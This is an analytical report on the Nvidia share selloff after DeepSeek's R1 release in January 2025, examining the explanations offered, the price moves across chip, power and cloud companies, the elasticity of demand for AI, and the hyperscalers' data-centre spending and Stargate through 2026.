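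Limited attention fits the date of the selloff better. Investors cannot read every technical report, and a training cost on a Chinese company's website is easy to miss over Christmas. Zhao's search data show that US interest in DeepSeek jumped on the day of R1's release and then climbed steadily. Anyone could understand the App Store ranking that Sunday without knowing how developers train models. But searches peaked the day after the selloff, so falling prices probably also drew attention to DeepSeek. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, found that R1's launch produced the highest spike in posts about any of five model families. Their weekly totals cannot show whether the spike came before or after the fall in prices.

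Attention also doesn't fully explain how professionals reacted. Every analyst covering Nvidia had certainly heard of DeepSeek by the morning of 31 January, when MarketWatch found that 61 of 67 still rated the shares a buy, almost the same proportion as in Bloomberg's November survey. Most analysts had either kept their view of the company or not yet published a new one.

### Jeffrey Emanuel's essay

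Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer and former hedge fund analyst, thought Wall Street had overlooked something, and on Friday 24 January he wrote a 12,000-word essay called *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*. At one point on Saturday morning, 35 people were reading it. That night, after well-known technology investors shared it, about 1,500 people were reading it at a time. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called it a "candidate for the most impactful short research report ever".

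DeepSeek was only one part of Emanuel's case. He also argued that developers might run short of good training text, which would reduce the need for giant training runs. Nvidia's largest customers were designing their own chips, and rival chipmakers were improving theirs. *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025) summarises the advantages that Emanuel thought protected Nvidia, including reliable software, programmers' familiarity with its CUDA system and fast connections between chips. Emanuel expected competitors to erode these advantages, arguing that "markets eventually find a way around artificial bottlenecks that generate super-normal profits" (quoted in TechRadar's *Is CoreWeave another WeWork*).

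This was mainly an argument about how long Nvidia could keep its margins. Emanuel told MarketWatch that investors should not pay 30 times earnings for a company that would earn exceptional profits for only a couple of years. Under the Gordon formula, if a company pays out all its profit and the discount rate is 10%, a price of 30 times next year's profit implies that profit will grow about 6.7% a year forever. With no growth, the shares would be worth 10 times next year's profit. An investor could accept Emanuel's argument and still expect AI to keep improving with scale, and Emanuel was very optimistic about AI.

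The timing makes it plausible that the essay contributed to the selloff, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the App Store ranking and everything else people read that weekend. Hedge funds later paid Emanuel $1,000 an hour for advice. This shows they took the argument seriously, but they may not have sold because of it. The essay had more readers in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, than in any other city, and Emanuel speculates from this that Nvidia employees did much of the selling. But Nvidia's financial quarter was ending that weekend, a time when many companies forbid their employees to trade.

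### Crowded holdings

Nvidia's shares had risen 171% in 2024 and were among those small investors traded most. When most people who like a share already own it, few buyers remain if the owners start to sell. An investor who read V3's report in December might have thought it bad for Nvidia but kept the shares because other people were still buying. Once DeepSeek was at the top of the App Store and widely discussed on social media, that investor had to assume the other owners had seen the same news and might sell first.

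Nvidia opened about 12.5% lower on Monday, so almost three-quarters of the day's fall happened before regular trading began. This fits many owners reaching the same conclusion over the weekend better than it fits a gradual slide in which each sale provoked the next. Crowding cannot explain why the selloff came on that particular Monday, but together with the burst of public attention it can explain why a month-old cost figure moved prices so much in one morning.

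## Did the selloff of 27 January 2025 mean that investors had lost faith in scale?

The selloff mostly did not mean that investors had lost faith in scale. They sold the companies that supply AI data centres with chips and electricity, but the same day they bid up Apple, Meta and many companies outside the technology industry. This suggests they expected AI to need less hardware, and perhaps to earn its developers less, rather than to stop improving. But several different beliefs could explain most of these price moves, and Nvidia's loss on its own is weak evidence for any of them.

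### Prices on 27 and 28 January

Nvidia's shares fell 17% to close at $118.58, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. That was four or five times an ordinary daily move in the shares the previous November. Reinicke, in *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, puts the loss in market value at $589 billion. That was more than double the previous one-day record for a company, $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

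The table shows changes from Friday's close to Monday's. Most of the figures come from Taboga and from Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025). The Broadcom and Oracle figures come from NBC DFW.

| Group | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia −17.0%, Broadcom −17%, PHLX Semiconductor Index −9.1% |
| Electricity | Vistra −28%, GE Vernova −21.5%, Constellation −20.8%, a fund of uranium and nuclear shares −11.1%, US utilities −3.6% |
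| Data-centre operators | Oracle −14%, Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9% |
| Other | Apple +3.3%, large US value shares (those with low prices relative to profits or assets) +1.7% |
| Broad indexes | Nasdaq 100 −3.0%, S&P 500 −1.5% |

The selloff was narrower than the falls in the broad indexes suggest. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth roughly $50 trillion in total, and Nvidia and Broadcom together lost almost $800 billion, enough to account for the index's entire fall. The other companies were therefore about flat on average. Axios' *DeepSeek's great news for the corporate world* (2025) adds that the Dow Jones index, in which Nvidia had only a small weight, rose.

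Electricity companies' shares also moved in different directions. Vistra and Constellation fell. They sell much of their power at market prices, so a boom in data centres could greatly increase their profits. Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power, whose returns depend more on regulators, rose.

Nvidia gained almost 9% on Tuesday, but from a lower price, so it recovered less than half of Monday's loss and was still about 10% below Friday's close. The Nasdaq 100 made up its losses within days, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak-out*. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) reports that Meta closed on Thursday 6.1% above its price of the previous Friday. But the suppliers did not recover with the index. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, wrote on his blog, Musings on Markets, that Nvidia, Broadcom, Constellation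 and Vistra had each lost more than 10% over the week.

### Was DeepSeek the cause?

Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* suggests that Nvidia's stock fell because someone had tipped off traders about Donald Trump's plan to put tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that Monday. It acknowledges having no proof, but questions why DeepSeek's success would be bad for Nvidia, whose chips DeepSeek had used for training, and finds it even harder to explain why investors took a week to react to R1. The stock also didn't fall again after the announcement, which would make sense if traders had already priced in the tariffs.

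The other price moves count against this theory. Apple depends on chips made in Taiwan, yet its shares rose. AMD depends on them as much as Nvidia does, but lost only about 6%. Vistra, which generates electricity, fell further than either chipmaker. More expensive chips might reduce the number of data centres and so the demand for power, but it would be strange for that indirect effect to hurt Vistra more than the tariff hurt the companies paying it. The selling had also begun hours earlier in Tokyo. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) reports that shares in SoftBank, a technology investor, and Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, each fell more than 8%.

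The same article mentions other news, including a tariff threat against Colombia on Sunday and a US central bank meeting later that week. Either might have moved the whole market a little, but neither gives investors a reason to sell Nvidia and buy Apple.

Crowded holdings are a harder explanation to dismiss. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that Vistra had been the second-best performer in the S&P 500 in 2024 and Constellation the tenth. Texas Pacific Land, which owns land in West Texas where investors hoped to see data centres, had been sixth, and it was down over 11% by mid-afternoon. Palantir, the top performer with a gain of 340%, was down 7% at that point, although it sells software and might have been expected to benefit from cheaper models. *US exceptionalism has a flipside* (Westbrook, 2025) described "a vicious unwind" of positions in data centres,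 cable-makers and electricity sellers.

When investors hold many shares for the same reason, a loss on one can make them sell the others, especially if they have borrowed to buy them. This would help explain why Vistra fell further than Nvidia, even though Nvidia depended far more on AI. It also means the size of each fall is a poor measure of how far investors revised their forecasts. The direction of the moves is more informative, because a general retreat from the previous year's winners would probably have hit Meta too.

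### Three readings of the selloff

Investors could have drawn at least three conclusions from DeepSeek's models. One was that bigger training runs would now bring little of value. Another was that the same capability needs fewer chips. A third was that models were becoming a commodity that many suppliers sell in nearly identical form, so no developer could charge much for them. The table shows the price moves each conclusion should have produced on its own.

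| Belief | Chipmakers | Power companies | Hyperscalers | Software firms and other users of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale no longer pays | Fall | Fall | Unclear: slower growth, but less to spend | No general gain |
| The same capability needs fewer chips | Fall, unless use grows enough to compensate | Same as chipmakers | Gain as buyers of chips, lose some protection from rivals | Rise |
| Models become a commodity | Unclear: more buyers, but poorer developers | Same as chipmakers | Fall if they sell models, rise if they mainly use or host them | Rise |

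The losses at chipmakers and power companies fit the claim that scale is no longer worthwhile, but DeepSeek's models were poor evidence for that claim because they were consistent with the scaling laws. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (Fast Company, 2025) argued, by contrast, that DeepSeek had undermined Sam Altman's belief that only massive computing power could lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, disagreed, writing in a post quoted in the article, "I would never bet against compute." One of his reasons was that the experiments developers run between big training runs also need chips.

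If investors had concluded that AI was close to its limits, they should also have marked down the companies that hoped to use it. Instead, Apple, Meta and large value shares rose. This suggests that investors had not reached that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because people who sell AI shares but want to stay in the stock market will buy other shares, whatever they think of AI. Zhao's event study, discussed below, gives better evidence.

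The belief that AI would need fewer chips fits more of the pattern. Taboga prefers this explanation, reasoning that analysts had forecast too much demand for chips if developers could train and run a leading model for a small fraction of the assumed cost. The fall in electricity shares supports this reading, since fewer chips would use less power. Broadcom, which helps Google and others design their own AI chips, fell as far as Nvidia. Jeffrey Emanuel's essay had warned that such chips would reduce Nvidia's profits, but if that warning had caused the selling, Broadcom should have gained at Nvidia's expense. Investors therefore seem to have worried more about total spending on AI chips than about who would supply them.

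The falls in Alphabet's and Microsoft's share prices are harder to explain. According to Axios, analysts expected the two companies, together with Amazon and Meta, to spend over $300 billion on capex that year. Companies spending that much should welcome news that they might need fewer chips.

Commoditisation could explain this. Alphabet sells access to its Gemini models, and Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI. Amazon mostly rents out computing power and hosts other companies' models, Meta gives its Llama models away and earns its money from advertising, and Apple had no leading model to protect. The more a company relied on selling a model, the worse its shares did. But the pattern covers only five companies, and a 2% move in a day is ordinary for any of them. Meta had also announced a large increase in capital spending just before the weekend, which may still have been affecting its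 shares.

Commoditisation might hurt chipmakers too, though more slowly. If OpenAI cannot charge high prices, it will struggle to raise money for data centres. Shares in SoftBank and Oracle, which were backing OpenAI's Stargate project, fell much further than Microsoft's. Axios columnist Dan Primack warned that Silicon Valley's investment in foundational models might never bring returns. A fall in chip shares is therefore consistent with all three beliefs, and many investors probably held a mixture of the last two.

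Investors did become less confident in the economic returns to scale. Axios writes that before the selloff, they had assumed nobody could compete with OpenAI without billions of dollars of funding. High costs reduced OpenAI's short-run profits but also kept competitors out. If a rival can match a leading model a few months later for much less money, the leader has less time to earn back what it spent. After R1, an investor could still believe that every tenfold increase in computing power makes models better, but conclude that paying for the next increase had become a worse investment.

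### What happened to companies that use AI?

Zhao tested whether the companies best placed to use DeepSeek's models gained from their release. The study, a preliminary draft from July 2025, covers 3,474 listed US companies. It leaves out the leading AI developers and makers of computers and electronics, which Zhao examines separately.

To measure exposure to generative AI, Zhao searched transcripts of the companies' quarterly earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". The 733 companies whose calls included at least one of these terms counted as highly exposed. Zhao then added up each company's abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January, estimating normal returns from the performance of the market as a whole, of small companies relative to large ones, and of value shares relative to the rest.

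The highly exposed companies beat the others by about 1.2%, after adjusting for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics. Companies that had talked only about older kinds of AI showed no significant gain. The exposed companies went on doing better for another month, whereas the gap should have closed if investors had simply been caught up in a week of excitement.

AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. This group is crude because it combines Nvidia with Apple, Tesla and every computer and electronics maker in the data. Within it, companies that had discussed generative AI on their calls did worse than those that had not.

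These results are the best evidence that investors had not given up on AI. If they had decided that models would stop getting better, or that AI was less useful than they had hoped, companies planning to use it would probably not have gained. The study is less useful for deciding between cheaper computing and commoditised models, since users gain from both. Gains were larger at companies with more reason to worry about leaking secrets, such as those that spend heavily on research. This suggests that open weights mattered, because these companies could run R1 on their own machines without sending data to OpenAI. But gains were also larger at companies short of money, which suggests that price mattered as well.

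The window opened on 21 January, the day President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion project that could have lifted the shares of any company that talked about AI. Zhao also tried a window from 24 to 28 January, after investors had had time to react to Stargate, and still found a significant gain, so Stargate cannot account for the whole result. Stargate probably made the suppliers' loss over the longer window look smaller by raising their shares before DeepSeek brought them down.

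A less obvious problem is that all 3,474 companies went through the same six trading days. Software firms tend to rise and fall together, so hundreds of them provide far fewer independent observations, and the usual statistical tests can make a chance difference look significant. Zhao repeated the comparison for the six trading days before R1's release and found no effect, which is reassuring, but this tests only one other window. Repeating it for a few hundred randomly chosen windows would show how often a 1.2% gap appears when nothing important has happened.

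Zhao multiplies the 1.2% gain by the exposed companies' combined value of $16.7 trillion to estimate that shareholders gained $200.4 billion. That is probably too high, because the regression gives small and giant companies the same weight, and the study found larger gains at small companies, which make up little of the $16.7 trillion. Even if the estimate is right, it is only about a third of what Nvidia lost in one day. But shareholders' gains and losses need not balance, because cheaper AI would also benefit private companies and consumers, and share prices don't reflect those benefits.

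### Would cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

Nvidia's defenders argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for its chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheaper and people found so many new uses for it.

Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is a constant, e, then the quantity is proportional to price^(−e). Spending is price times quantity, so

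spending ∝ price^(1 − e)

Suppose the price of AI falls to a tenth of what it was.

| Elasticity (e) | Amount of AI people use | Spending compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32% |
| 0.92 | 8.3 times as much | 83% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | 200% |

The last column also shows demand for chips. If each chip can produce ten times as many answers, and competition makes sellers pass the whole saving on to customers, then supplying twenty times as many answers will take twice as many chips.

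An elasticity of 0.92 would reduce demand for chips by 17%, the same percentage as Nvidia's fall, while an elasticity of 1.08 would increase it by 20%. Nobody in January 2025 could have estimated the elasticity of demand for AI precisely enough to distinguish 0.92 from 1.08, so well-informed investors could easily disagree about whether DeepSeek was good or bad for Nvidia.

Several analysts were optimistic. In a note quoted by NBC DFW, Cantor said the fear that spending on AI chips had peaked was "farthest from the truth" and expected the industry to end up "wanting more compute, not less". Understanding AI argues that the cost of computing had fallen for 60 years while Intel and Nvidia grew rapidly, because demand rose faster than the cost fell. It adds that reasoning models strengthen the case, since people will let them generate more tokens if tokens are cheap.

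The history of computing is encouraging for Nvidia, but it doesn't measure the elasticity. Over those 60 years people also became richer, and engineers invented personal computers, the internet and smartphones, so some of the growth in demand would have happened at constant prices.

Other optimists made different arguments. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, wrote that the news "should only make you feel better" about AI, because companies would get more performance for each dollar. That is a good reason to buy shares in companies that use AI, but it doesn't establish whether those companies would spend more on it in total. Dan Ives of Wedbush told investors to treat the fall as a buying opportunity, arguing that no major US company would build on DeepSeek's models. But American developers could copy DeepSeek's published methods without using its models, and would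 then need fewer chips for the same work.

On the pessimistic side, Axios expected cheaper AI to hurt Nvidia and power companies but help the many more companies that buy AI. David Morrison, an analyst at the broker Trade Nation, said investors were having to rethink the outlook for capital spending. The fund manager T. Rowe Price's *Market Update* (2025) came close to this position. It suggested that companies might adopt AI sooner and at lower cost, with "less demand on energy and infrastructure", which amounts to assuming an elasticity below 1.

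The formula leaves out several things that matter to Nvidia:

- Demand takes time to respond. A company can cancel an order for chips in a week, but its customers may need years to find new uses for cheap AI, so spending could dip before it rises.
- The elasticity may change as prices fall. Demand could be very responsive at first and much less so once people have all the AI help they want.
- Training is different from inference. A developer that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the chips may use the savings to train a better one, but only if it thinks the better model will pay. At this point the argument about elasticity depends on the older one about scaling.
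- Higher sales do not guarantee higher profits. If Nvidia sold twice as many chips but had to halve its profit on each one to keep customers from switching to rivals, it would be no better off.

Investors had also expected AI to get cheaper before they heard of DeepSeek, so R1 could change Nvidia's value only to the extent that the cost of AI fell sooner or further than they had assumed.

### How much can a 17% fall reveal?

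Even if DeepSeek caused the whole of Nvidia's fall, very different beliefs could have produced it. Suppose investors see two possible futures. In the good one Nvidia is worth V, and in the bad one, where demand for its chips collapses, it is worth half as much. If p is the probability they give to the bad future, and they care only about the average outcome, then

value = V × (1 − p/2)

If investors had previously given the bad future no chance, a 17% fall means that they now give it a 34% chance. If they had started at 20%, they are now at about 51%. In both cases they have become much more worried, but they still think the bad future is at most about as likely as not.

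Suppose instead that investors are certain DeepSeek will reduce all of Nvidia's future profits by 17%. The share price falls by the same amount, but nobody expects a disaster.

A rise in the discount rate would also produce a fall of this size. At the 30 times earnings that Emanuel objected to, the Gordon formula gives a 17% lower value if the discount rate rises from 10% to 10.7%, or if expected growth falls from 6.7% to about 6%. Axios similarly wrote that week that small changes to either number could easily take a trillion dollars off Nvidia's value.

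Option prices could help distinguish these cases. Investors who are unsure which of two futures will happen should expect the shares eventually to rise by about a fifth or fall by about 40%, so they will pay a lot for options that protect them against the fall. Investors who are certain of a 17% loss have no new reason to buy protection. A researcher would need to look at options that expire in a year or more, because short-dated ones become expensive after any sudden fall.

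In the example with two futures, if investors started with the probability of the bad future at zero, Tuesday's 9% rebound means that it dropped from 34% to about 19% overnight. It is hard to say what investors could have learned about AI in that time to justify the change. More likely, some of Monday's fall came from people selling in a hurry, and others bought once the shares looked cheap. This is a reason to give Monday's closing price less weight than the price at which the shares settled over the following days.

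### Two valuations of Nvidia

Damodaran and the research firm Morningstar both published estimates of Nvidia's value that week, so readers can compare how two experienced analysts valued the company after the same news.

Damodaran had last valued Nvidia in September 2024, at $87 a share. In slides setting out the assumptions, Damodaran projected that AI chip sales would grow from $80 billion in 2024 to $500 billion a decade later, while Nvidia's market share would fall from 80% to 60%. To support a chip market that large, AI products and services would need to bring in $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year, with about a fifth of that spent on infrastructure.

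After the selloff, Damodaran accepted that AI needed fewer chips and cut his forecast for the chip market in 2035 to $300 billion. His post on Musings on Markets divides AI into two markets. In one, which includes most of what consumers use, cheap models are good enough, so competitors will flood in and prices will be low. In the other, mainly for businesses and governments, developers will still need to invest heavily in chips and data centres, and they will earn high profits if they succeed. He therefore expected scale to remain profitable at the top of the market. He reached this view even though he dismissed DeepSeek's reported cost of a few million dollars as "fantasy" and guessed that the true total was in the hundreds of millions.

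With Nvidia's market share and operating margin both still at 60%, the smaller market cuts its 2035 operating profit from AI chips by 40%, from $180 billion to $108 billion. Yet Damodaran's estimate of the share's value fell by only about 10%, from $87 to $78. He attributes most of this decline to the smaller chip market and the rest to a higher discount rate. But the new valuation also included another quarter of very strong results, which presumably offset part of the cut. The 10% decline therefore doesn't measure the effect of DeepSeek alone.

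Morningstar left its estimate for Nvidia at $130. Colello (2025), in *Nvidia*, doubted that the big cloud companies would pause their plans and thought they would keep buying every chip they could get, because demand still exceeded supply. He had also long expected developers to find ways to make models slimmer, so R1 surprised him less than it surprised the market. He still rated the uncertainty around the estimate as very high. Analysts had made the same argument about supply in November, and its weakness both times is that it covers only the next few quarters.

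Nvidia traded at about $143 before the selloff, 10% above Morningstar's estimate of its value, and fell to 9% below that estimate afterwards. By that estimate, investors went from too optimistic to too pessimistic in one day. By Damodaran's estimate, they were still far too optimistic, since the price of $123 at the time of his post was 58% above it, compared with only 25% in September.

The two estimates differ by $52 a share, or roughly $1.3 trillion for the whole company, which is more than twice the market value Nvidia lost on 27 January. DeepSeek accounts for little of that difference, because Morningstar's $130 was already $43 above Damodaran's September figure.

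## Why did spending on data centres keep rising, and did investors approve?

Nvidia's largest customers bought more chips after the selloff of 27 January 2025, although investors had sold its shares mostly because they expected those customers to need fewer. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and by late October 2026 they planned to spend about $740 billion that year. Executives expected people to find more uses for AI as it got cheaper, cloud customers were waiting for capacity, and no company wanted to fall behind the others.

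Shareholders tended to accept higher spending from a company whose existing business was growing faster than they expected, and to sell when growth disappointed. They became more demanding in 2026, as spending at most of the companies began to exceed the cash they earned.

### The plans for 2025

All four companies published a spending figure between 3 January and 6 February 2025, a period that included the DeepSeek selloff. Microsoft gave its figure in a blog post about national policy, *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025). Zuckerberg announced Meta's plan on Facebook, as Data Center Knowledge's *Zuckerberg Says Meta to Spend Up to $65B on AI* (2025) reported. Alphabet and Amazon gave theirs with their quarterly results.

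| Date | Company | Plan | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 3 Jan | Microsoft | About $80 billion in the financial year to June 2025 | +1% that afternoon |
| Fri 24 Jan | Meta | Up to $65 billion | +1.7% that day |
| Mon 27 Jan | | *DeepSeek selloff* | |
| Wed 29 Jan | Microsoft | Defends its spending | Almost −6% on Thursday |
| Wed 29 Jan | Meta | Confirms $60–65 billion | +1.6% on Thursday |
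| Tue 4 Feb | Alphabet | $75 billion | −7.9% late on Wednesday |
| Thu 6 Feb | Amazon | About $100 billion | −4.1% on Friday afternoon |

Alphabet and Amazon announced their plans after the selloff, and Microsoft and Meta stood by theirs. But these figures are limited evidence of how the companies responded to DeepSeek. Microsoft's financial year had begun the previous July, so it had probably spent much of the $80 billion already. NBC Connecticut's *Amazon plans to spend $100 billion this year* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the $26.3 billion the company spent in the last quarter of 2024 was a fair guide to 2025. Four such quarters come to about $105 billion, so Amazon planned to keep spending at about the same pace.

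Alphabet's figure surprised analysts, who had expected about $58 billion, up from the $52.5 billion it spent in 2024 (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued that the falling cost of using AI would "make more use cases feasible". Benzinga's *Amazon To Pour Nearly $100 Billion Into AI In 2025* reported that Jassy also expected inference to become much cheaper, and planned to spend more anyway. Both were in effect assuming that total spending on AI would rise as its price fell. Alphabet also had a more immediate reason to build, since its chief financial officer blamed a shortage of capacity for some of the quarter's weak cloud growth.

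Some investors had hoped for spending cuts. A commentator quoted in Kitco's *S&P 500 flat as declines in Microsoft, Nvidia offset other tech gains* (2025) said they had been waiting to hear whether capital spending would decline. Dave Wagner, whose firm Aptus held Alphabet shares, thought DeepSeek had started to show the market that developers could do some things more efficiently. He also thought investors might be starting to dislike the continued rise in spending.

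The share price falls in early February are poor evidence that investors disliked the spending, because each company also reported other disappointing news. Alphabet's cloud revenue grew 30%, less than the 32.3% analysts had expected. Amazon forecast weak sales, and *Why Amazon Stock Is Sinking Today* (finanzen.at, 2025) attributed the fall in its shares to that forecast.

### From $320 billion to $740 billion

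The four companies exceeded their spending plans for 2025, which totalled about $320 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* puts their actual spending for 2025 at about $410 billion. Amazon spent roughly $130 billion. In April, Meta raised its plan to as much as $72 billion, though Oreskovic (2025), in *Meta's capex inflation*, attributed part of the increase to President Trump's tariffs. That part buys no extra computing power.

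Analysts then underestimated spending for 2026. In January, their average forecast for the four companies was about $475 billion, according to a Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal. By 5 February, the three companies other than Microsoft had announced plans to spend up to $520 billion combined.

| Company | Plan for 2025, early 2025 | Plan for 2026, early 2026 | Plan for 2026, late October 2026 |
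|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $100 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $75 billion | Up to $185 billion | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $80 billion (financial year) | | $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $65 billion | Up to $135 billion | Up to $145 billion |
| Total | $320 billion | | $740 billion |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compiles the October figures from company results and earnings calls. The total is a maximum because Alphabet and Meta gave upper limits. It is still 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025 and 56% more than analysts had forecast in January. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, planned to spend up to $88 billion more.

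These capex figures also leave out some of what the companies have agreed to pay. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, described one example in its March 2026 review of markets. A separate company, in which the hyperscaler holds only a minority stake, borrows money to build a data centre, and the hyperscaler promises to rent it for many years. The BIS called this "shadow borrowing" because the promise works much like a debt but mostly stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The rent will count as an operating cost in later years, so it doesn't appear in this year's capex.

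### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. OpenAI promised $500 billion of data centres in the United States over four years, with $100 billion to be deployed immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, were to provide the initial equity. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm, which SoftBank controls, joined as technology partners.

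On 22 January SoftBank rose more than 10% in Tokyo, Oracle almost 7% and Nvidia more than 4%, which added about $150 billion to Nvidia's market value. If half of the $500 billion went on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia kept 55% of that as profit, as it was doing at the time, it would earn about $140 billion over four years, slightly less than that gain. Investors probably took the announcement as a sign of strong demand elsewhere too, and some of the gain was probably noise, since a 4% move was ordinary for Nvidia. If the project alone explained the gain, investors must have expected the partners to build everything they had promised. Oracle lost 14% in the DeepSeek selloff the following Monday, about twice what it had gained on 22 January.

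Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and ran a rival developer, posted within hours that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman denied it. When CNBC asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the dispute, he replied, "I'm good for my $80 billion." Microsoft could pay for its data centres from its profits, while OpenAI was losing money and SoftBank would have to borrow or sell assets.

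Oracle became the main builder. In July 2025 it agreed with OpenAI to develop data centres able to draw another 4.5 gigawatts of electricity, and in September the partners named five more sites. On 9 September Oracle reported $455 billion of signed contracts for future revenue, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Its shares rose 36% the next day, their largest one-day gain since 1992. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay about $300 billion of that total over roughly five years. That is about $60 billion a year, several times OpenAI's annual revenue at the time.

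Investors' view of the contract changed as they considered who would pay for it. To earn the promised revenue, Oracle had to buy the chips and build the data centres before OpenAI paid it, which committed Oracle to enormous capital spending. By January 2026, Insurance Journal reported, investors were "especially skeptical" that OpenAI could spend the more than $1 trillion it had committed to infrastructure. SoftBank had just halted talks to buy Switch, a data-centre operator, in another setback for Stargate.

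Oracle said on 20 November 2026 that it had all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). It had raised about $20 billion that month, half from new shares and half from bonds, and was also relying on credit from suppliers and on advance payments and hardware from customers. Its shares rose as much as 3.3% after hours. But the money was expensive, with Oracle paying 7% to 8.65% interest on the bonds and selling the shares at $116 each, less than half their price before the September 2025 jump.

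Construction has gone more slowly than the announcement suggested, though a good deal is under way:

- **Abilene, Texas.** Oracle says the first campus is close to completion.
- **Shackelford County, Texas.** Regulators have fully permitted Oracle's next gigawatt-scale site.
- **New Mexico.** A Russian technology site, in *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* (Darth Sahara, 2026), describes this as Stargate's largest site, costing $165 billion, and reports protests and lawsuits against it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists it as under construction.
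- **Ohio.** In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus that a SoftBank subsidiary, SB Energy, will build and own. The partners plan at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure for it. They expect the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity in 2028 and construction to last through 2032.

*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September that the two companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because the gigawatt projects would not be ready in time to meet current demand.

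Nvidia's involvement makes the Ohio deal weaker evidence of what independent investors believe. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts with its own credit. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy cannot find another tenant, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses, paying up to $105 billion if the site has to be sold. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. The campus will house hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has a good commercial reason to support the deal even if other lenders consider OpenAI too risky. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia could lose both sales and the money it owes under the guarantee.

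### When did investors approve?

Meta and Microsoft both defended heavy spending on the evening of 29 January 2025, and the next day Meta's shares rose while Microsoft's fell. An analyst quoted in an earlier Cyprus Mail (2025) report had said that Meta's advertising revenue "easily justifies" its investment. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had grown more slowly than analysts expected, and its forecast was also weak. Fortune (2025) added that DeepSeek had made some investors question Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI's models.

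Over the rest of 2025, investors "largely cheered" rising capital spending budgets, as Insurance Journal put it. Lenders became wary sooner than shareholders. BIS's *Volatility challenges risk-taking* (2025) reported that markets had not received technology companies' recent data-centre bonds favourably, with investors wanting a slightly higher yield over government bonds to hold them.

The table shows the main responses in 2026. Companies nearly always announce spending with their results, so each price change reflects both.

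| Date | Company | Spending | Other results | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Jan | Microsoft | A record | Cloud growth slowed | −10% |
| 5 Feb | Alphabet | Up to $185 billion in 2026 | | −0.5% |
| 6 Feb | Amazon | $200 billion in 2026; analysts expected $150 billion | | −5.6% |
| 22 Oct | Meta | Raised its outlook | Profit above forecasts | −3% before trading opened |
| 28 Oct | Microsoft | $45.2 billion in the quarter, below forecasts | Azure grew 48%; profit above forecasts | About +4% after hours |
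| 29 Oct | Alphabet | $51.4 billion in the quarter | Cloud grew 103%; search and profit below forecasts | Almost −13% |
| 29 Oct | Amazon | Repeated its $220 billion plan | Revenue and profit below forecasts | About −7% after hours |

Amazon's fall on 6 February is the clearest case of investors objecting to spending. China Daily's *Amazon falls after vow to spend $200b on AI this year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries that the investment might never pay off. The S&P 500 rose about 2% that day, according to *Stock Market Today, Feb. 6* (2026), so Amazon's abnormal return was about −7.5% if its shares normally move in line with the market.

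The raw 5.6% fall in Amazon's shares took roughly $130 billion off its market value, more than twice the $50 billion of spending that analysts had not expected. Even if that $50 billion earned nothing back, it would not explain the whole fall. Investors may have assumed that spending would be higher in later years too, or that Amazon needed to spend more than they had thought just to keep its customers.

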